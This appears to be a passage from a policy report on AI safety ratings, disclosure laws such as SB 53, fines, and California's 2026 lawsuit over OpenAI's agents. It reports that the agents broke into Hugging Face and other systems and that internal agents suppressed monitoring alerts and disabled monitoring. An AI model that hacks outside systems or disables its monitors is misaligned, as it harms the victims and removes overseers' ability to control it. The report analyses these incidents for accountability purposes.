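The evidence came from public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Answering the survey was one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor safety practices from poor disclosure. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's good relative standing in risk assessment doesn't reflect that failure.

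Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. One indicator asks whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard when users can download the model. But a model is also riskier if users can remove its safeguards, so a low mark on this indicator may be fair. Mistral also has not published a safety framework, though it could write one for open models.

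SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, grades only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria have published weights and cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Definite commitments score higher than wording such as "we may consider".

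Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The ratings are based only on public frameworks, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that SaferAI scored. Companies also get credit for setting a danger threshold, even one too high to be useful, and for promises they may not keep. For example, xAI had committed to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

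The table sets these results beside those on the dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built from safety benchmarks.

| Company | Future of Life Institute: company practices | SaferAI: written promises | Emmerson and colleagues: model behaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | 73.5 (B+) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 67.5 (B) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% | 50.9 (C) |
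| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | 33.9 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% | 59.6 (C+) |

The three sources agree on the top two companies but not on xAI, which came third of nine on the benchmarks and seventh of the same nine in the institute's index. The index's reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors. Both results can be right, because a model can do well in tests while its developer handles misuse badly. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on another comparison in December. It covered how models behave as autonomous agents, and open models did worst.

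### How weights and averages change the result

Suppose an assessor scores two imaginary companies out of 100 in three areas.

| | Testing for dangerous abilities | Security of model weights | Control of internal AI agents | Average, equal weights | Average, with control of agents counting for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 95 | 85 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| Company B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

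Company A scores higher if the areas count equally, and Company B scores higher if control of agents counts for half. Neither average shows that A can barely control the agents inside its own network. A buyer who saw only the score of 70 would think A was the safer choice, although its agents might be the most likely to break into another company.

Requiring at least 50 points in every area would expose the problem, because A would fail and B would pass. The same approach would considerably lower the Future of Life Institute's grades. If a company's overall grade could not exceed its lowest area grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+ and Google DeepMind a D because of their grades for existential safety. The other six companies would fail.

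The choice of weights can change the order of companies in real ratings too. SaferAI weights its four areas equally, which puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. If risk identification and analysis counted for 30% each, and treatment and governance for 20% each, OpenAI would lead with 32.6% to Anthropic's 32.1%. Readers can work this out because SaferAI publishes its weights and area scores. They can't do the same within an area of the institute's index, because the experts' weights are unknown.

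Some choices of weight depend on what "safe" means. Emmerson and colleagues let users combine a model's safety score, s, with its general capability, c, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose a well-behaved, powerful model has s = 80 and c = 60, and a badly behaved, weaker one has s = 60 and c = 30. At w = 0, only behaviour counts, so the powerful model scores 80 and the weaker one 60. At w = 0.5, the weaker model scores higher, at about 65 to 57, because it can do less damage when it misbehaves. A customer may care more about behaviour and a security official more about possible damage, so a single published weight would not suit both.

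Scores also need a margin of error. Suppose each area score in the example has a margin of 10 points either way at the 95% confidence level, and the errors are independent. The margin on the difference between the two equally weighted averages is then about 8 points, so A's five-point lead could be due to chance. A's score of 30 for control of agents is still clearly below the minimum of 50, so checking scores against a minimum can be reliable even when the ranking is not.

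These examples suggest that a useful grade needs a minimum score in each area, published weights and a stated margin of error. The area scores should appear beside the overall grade, so readers with different priorities can apply their own weights.

### Arguments for and against grades

A hospital choosing an AI supplier can use a grade as a starting point and ask about any area where the supplier scored low. An insurer could use area scores similarly when setting premiums. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the institute's scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs, so they are more useful for judging suppliers than products.

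Comparison can also show legislators what is practical. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. A developer can hardly call a commitment impossible if a competitor has already made it. Separate audit opinions on each company's own framework would not provide this comparison.

Critics can reasonably object that grades look more precise than they are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI 2.31 points and a C+. In the next edition, a drop of 0.03 points, to 2.28, lowered its grade to a C. The institute's report gives this result as a C in the table and a C+ in the text. Publishing the range of the experts' grades, without their names, would show readers how little such a change means.

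Companies may also work to improve their score instead of their safety. Under SaferAI's method, a developer can gain points by changing "we may consider" to "we will", even if nothing changes inside the company. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings could encourage promises made mainly for reputation. But in California, large developers must follow their published frameworks, so a firmer promise has legal consequences. Test scores are harder to protect from gaming, and graders would need to vary their tests, as American crash testers did.

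The most serious danger is that officials and buyers stop looking beyond the grade, as they did when financial rules relied on credit ratings. A warning on the report is unlikely to prevent this once a good grade brings a government contract or protection in court. Legislators should therefore not attach such benefits to an overall grade. A compulsory audit could instead give an opinion on each important claim and state the assurance level of each opinion. Independent groups could still publish grades for people who want to compare companies. An agency buying an AI system could then refuse any supplier with an adverse opinion on its control of internal agents, even if the supplier's overall grade was good.

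## Enforcing the rules and telling whether opacity has fallen

If a government refuses to buy from developers that have received an adverse opinion, developers have a financial reason to avoid one. Most disclosure laws rely on fines instead. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect. New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

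### Fines compared with revenue

In August 2026, OpenAI was reportedly taking in about $40 billion a year, based on projecting its recent revenue over a full year. No auditor has confirmed that figure, and later reports put it higher, but it shows the rough scale of the fines. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes and $3 million in about 39. A 3% fine would be $1.2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The actual European maximum would be lower for a fast-growing company, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year.

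A developer may also expect to escape detection. Suppose releasing a model before its tests are finished earns a company 1% of a week's revenue, or $7.7 million, and officials would discover the violation one time in ten. The fine would have to exceed $77 million for the violation to lose money on average. California's maximum fine for a single violation is far below that amount, and the EU's is far above it.

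Large fines achieve little if officials never impose them, as happened for years when clinical trial results were reported late. Officials also need staff who can understand the evidence. In November 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

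A company that reports its own violation should pay a much smaller fine than one caught hiding it. If outsiders would find a quarter of hidden violations and the fine for each is $100 million, hiding one costs $25 million on average. The fine for a self-reported violation must therefore be below $25 million for reporting to cost less than hiding.

### Whistleblowers, buyers and false statements

Employees often know about a violation before any official does. Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance* explains that SB 53 protects whistleblowers who raise concerns about critical risks. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it is breaking SB 53. Large developers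 must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Staff in other jobs have to rely on general employment law. SB 53 also does not list outside assessors among the people an employee may tell, so it would offer little protection for conversations with METR. One of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said the company had given such conversations as its reason. Warnings to managers about losing the ability to monitor AI agents might be protected if the danger was specific and substantial enough.

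Officials can also restrict a company's access to the market. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU, which could cost the provider far more than a fine but would also hurt customers who depend on the model. Public agencies could require a completed evaluation form as a condition of their contracts. This requires no lawsuit, but a developer with plenty of private customers could turn the contract down, and an agency that badly wants the best model might drop the requirement.

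Liability for false statements applies to whatever a company chooses to say. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and consumer protection law covers a much wider range of claims. California relied on consumer protection law when it became the first state to sue over the summer's break-ins.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026. Around the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court.

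International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

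News coverage of the suit mentions no claim under SB 53, although a breach of that law could count as unlawful conduct under the first claim. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake. The state's first major case about frontier AI safety therefore appears to rest mainly on much older law.

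The state wants court orders to make OpenAI's testing safer, repayment of money gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty would depend far more on what the court counts as a violation than on the $2,500 rate. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about five minutes of revenue. If it counted a million misled users as separate violations, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

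OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are self-reported losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of lost control and a description of each case, and the state says it has received neither. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

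OpenAI denies stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) reports that the company says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Its spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the company's technical report and an independent report it had commissioned and published. Anthropic's break-ins support his point that the problem is common, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its controls. No court has ruled on either claim.

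The suit could reveal more than SB 53 does. Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor who studied restaurant grades, told Detrow and Myrow's programme that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened." A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private, but a state could insist that any settlement include a published statement of facts.

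### Other attempts at enforcement

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's anti-hacking law, which prohibits intentionally accessing computers without permission. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's founder acted after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must normally show that they lost money or property, and the nonprofit says that, to its knowledge, it has not been hacked by an AI agent. Intent may also be hard to prove when the company's agents chose the target themselves.

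Other authorities have different aims. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and told the company to preserve its records of the break-in. The Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide investigation, which could take years. Florida's attorney general sought a court order that would go well beyond disclosure by stopping OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

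SB 53 has already led to at least one public accusation. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, claimed OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. The claim is unproven, but it shows how a published commitment can help enforcement, because outsiders can compare it with the documents on the company's website without seeing internal records. They cannot check the confidential summaries that developers send to state officials this way.

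The European Commission can request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. A request takes little staff time, which makes it a useful first step for a regulator with few staff. It also leaves a record that officials can use later if the answer proves false.

### Six measures of opacity

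Enforcement can make companies publish more without making them less opaque. A 300-page system card that leaves out the evaluation harness may be less useful than a 50-page card that includes it. The following measures would show whether outsiders can find out more than before.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields completed | Usable answers as a share of the fields that apply | Vague answers may count as complete |
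| Claims an outsider could reproduce | A random sample of claims that an assessor tries to repeat from published information | Some important claims need secret test questions |
| Tests listed but unreported | Registered tests with no published result | Falls if the developer stops registering tests |
| Share redacted | Findings with an important passage removed, as a share of all findings | Depends on who judges importance |
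| Days from incident to disclosure | Separate counts to the victim, the authority and the public | Leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed |
| Problems found first by outsiders | Their share of all known problems | Rises when outsiders get better access |

Counting redacted findings would measure opacity much better than counting redacted words. A company might remove 2% of a report's words but withhold the one number readers need, or remove 20% and withhold only harmless technical details.

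The length of a disclosure delay depends on the date from which it is counted. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The delay was eight days from the end of the attack and one day from OpenAI's discovery. The first figure measures how well the company monitors its models, and the second measures how quickly it discloses what it finds.

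An incident in Australia shows why notice to victims should be counted separately. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not tell Australia until later. The company needs better monitoring if it did not know about the break-in, or a deadline for telling victims if it knew and waited. SB 53's 15-day deadline applies to reports to the state, not to the victim.

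Recent incidents will also seem to come to light faster than old ones. On 31 December, every publicly known incident from that month will have been disclosed in less than a month, because the slower disclosures have not happened yet. A fair comparison would follow every incident for the same period, such as six months, and measure the share disclosed by then.

Problems found by outsiders can help estimate how many remain hidden. Suppose a developer finds 40 incidents in a year, outsiders independently find 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Outsiders found a tenth of the developer's incidents (4 out of 40), so if they found the same share of all incidents, there were about 100:

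40 × 10 / 4 = 100

The two lists contain 46 different incidents, so about 54 remain unknown. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. The estimate will be too low if both sides mainly find the obvious incidents. The method also works only if the developer draws up its list before seeing the outsiders' list.

### What changed after SB 53 took effect

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so the simplest test of its effect is to compare reports from 2025 and 2026. Including developers outside the law, such as those below its revenue threshold, makes the test better, because companies might have changed their reports anyway. The EU code arrived in 2025, newer models have more dangerous abilities to describe, and the Hugging Face break-in increased public pressure.

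Suppose the companies covered by the law completed 35% of the fields in a standard form before it took effect and 50% afterwards, while other developers went from 20% to 28%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(50 − 35) − (28 − 20) = 7 percentage points

With only five large developers, one company could account for the whole effect. If four improved by as much as the comparison group and the fifth improved by 35 points more, the average effect would still be 7 points. Researchers should publish the result for each company. They could also compare subjects within the same system card, because SB 53 covers catastrophic risks but not, for example, bias. If reporting on both improved equally, the law is less likely to be the cause.

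Reed and colleagues' scores for spring 2025 and the 2025 transparency index already provide a baseline. Scoring 2026 cards on the same criteria would allow a comparison. A long, detailed card such as the one for Opus 5 isn't enough to show a change, because Anthropic also published detailed cards before the law.

The evidence on incidents is less encouraging. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Much of what the public learned came from victims, company announcements and the attorney general's investigation. SB 53 may have given officials more information about incidents, but they have not yet published even the anonymised totals.

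OpenAI changed its policy in September, when it published a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain." The timing suggests that the break-in mattered more than SB 53 in prompting the change. In August, Chen (2026) had reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company wanted the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, which is when the Hugging Face attack occurred.

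So far, SB 53 has given outsiders published commitments to check, but there is little sign that it has made incidents public sooner. A firmer conclusion would require the comparison of system cards and at least one year of incident totals.

### How disclosure rules can backfire

Fear of lawsuits could make companies' statements even vaguer. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight. A lawyer reading that complaint might advise another developer to promise only "appropriate" oversight. Officials could discourage this by treating an answer that nobody can check as if it had been left blank.

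The complaint also uses OpenAI's admissions against it. The Associated Press reported that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state has good reason to use relevant evidence, but companies will write less down if they are regularly sued over what they disclose while those that stay silent escape notice. The smaller fine for self-reported violations would help, provided it did not also protect the company from paying victims.

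Developers might also run fewer tests. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of a bad result, and publishing that result would cost the company $50 million in lost sales. The test's expected cost is then $10 million, so a company that values the information at $5 million will skip it. A law creates this incentive if it requires developers to publish results but lets them choose the tests. Requiring a minimum set of tests removes the incentive for that set, but companies may still avoid more exploratory tests, which can find dangers nobody expected.

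Box-ticking is harder to detect because every document may be complete. An assessor could ask staff what they changed in response to the last five bad results. If they can't name anything, the tests may have become a formality. Regulators could also delete reporting fields that nobody uses, so that staff have more time to investigate strange results.

A completed report may reassure people more than it should. If a developer announces that it passed an independent check, customers may give its agents access to more of their systems. Suppose the check halves the chance of a serious failure, but customers triple the number of systems the agents can reach. If the damage from a failure grows in proportion to that number, the expected harm rises by half. Assessors should therefore state which uses their findings cover, and insurers or regulators should watch how customers respond.

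### The case against relying on evaluations

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction oppose the whole approach. They argue that tests matter only if someone must act on a bad result, and that companies have generally remained free to release a model whatever outside evaluators find. Evaluators depend on developers for access, so their presence may mainly improve the companies' image. Testing also uses money and talent that could go into campaigning for binding limits.

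The critics' strongest argument is that when experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, the company building it should have to prove that its work is safe before continuing. Evaluation regimes usually put the burden of proof on outsiders instead, and development continues until they demonstrate that a model is dangerous.

Supporters reply that assessors make binding rules easier to pass. Legislatures are more likely to require inspections that people already know how to carry out, and Illinois could hardly demand yearly audits if nobody offered them. Gujarat had pollution audits for more than a decade before researchers showed how to get auditors to report honestly. Public evidence can also change a company's conduct without a legal order. OpenAI paused training of its latest models after the public learned that its agents had targeted US government websites. The critics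 can fairly answer that the pause was voluntary and OpenAI can decide when to end it.

The complaint about the burden of proof is harder to answer. A law could require developers to pass certain tests before continuing, but tests can establish only the minimum a model can do, so no developer could currently prove that a frontier model is safe. Taken literally, the critics' rule would stop frontier development. Some critics want that, and better system cards will not change their minds. Legislators who are unwilling to stop development can still adopt part of the idea by making missing evidence count against the developer. For example, a developer would have to keep its agents off the internet until it had tested whether they could escape its controls.
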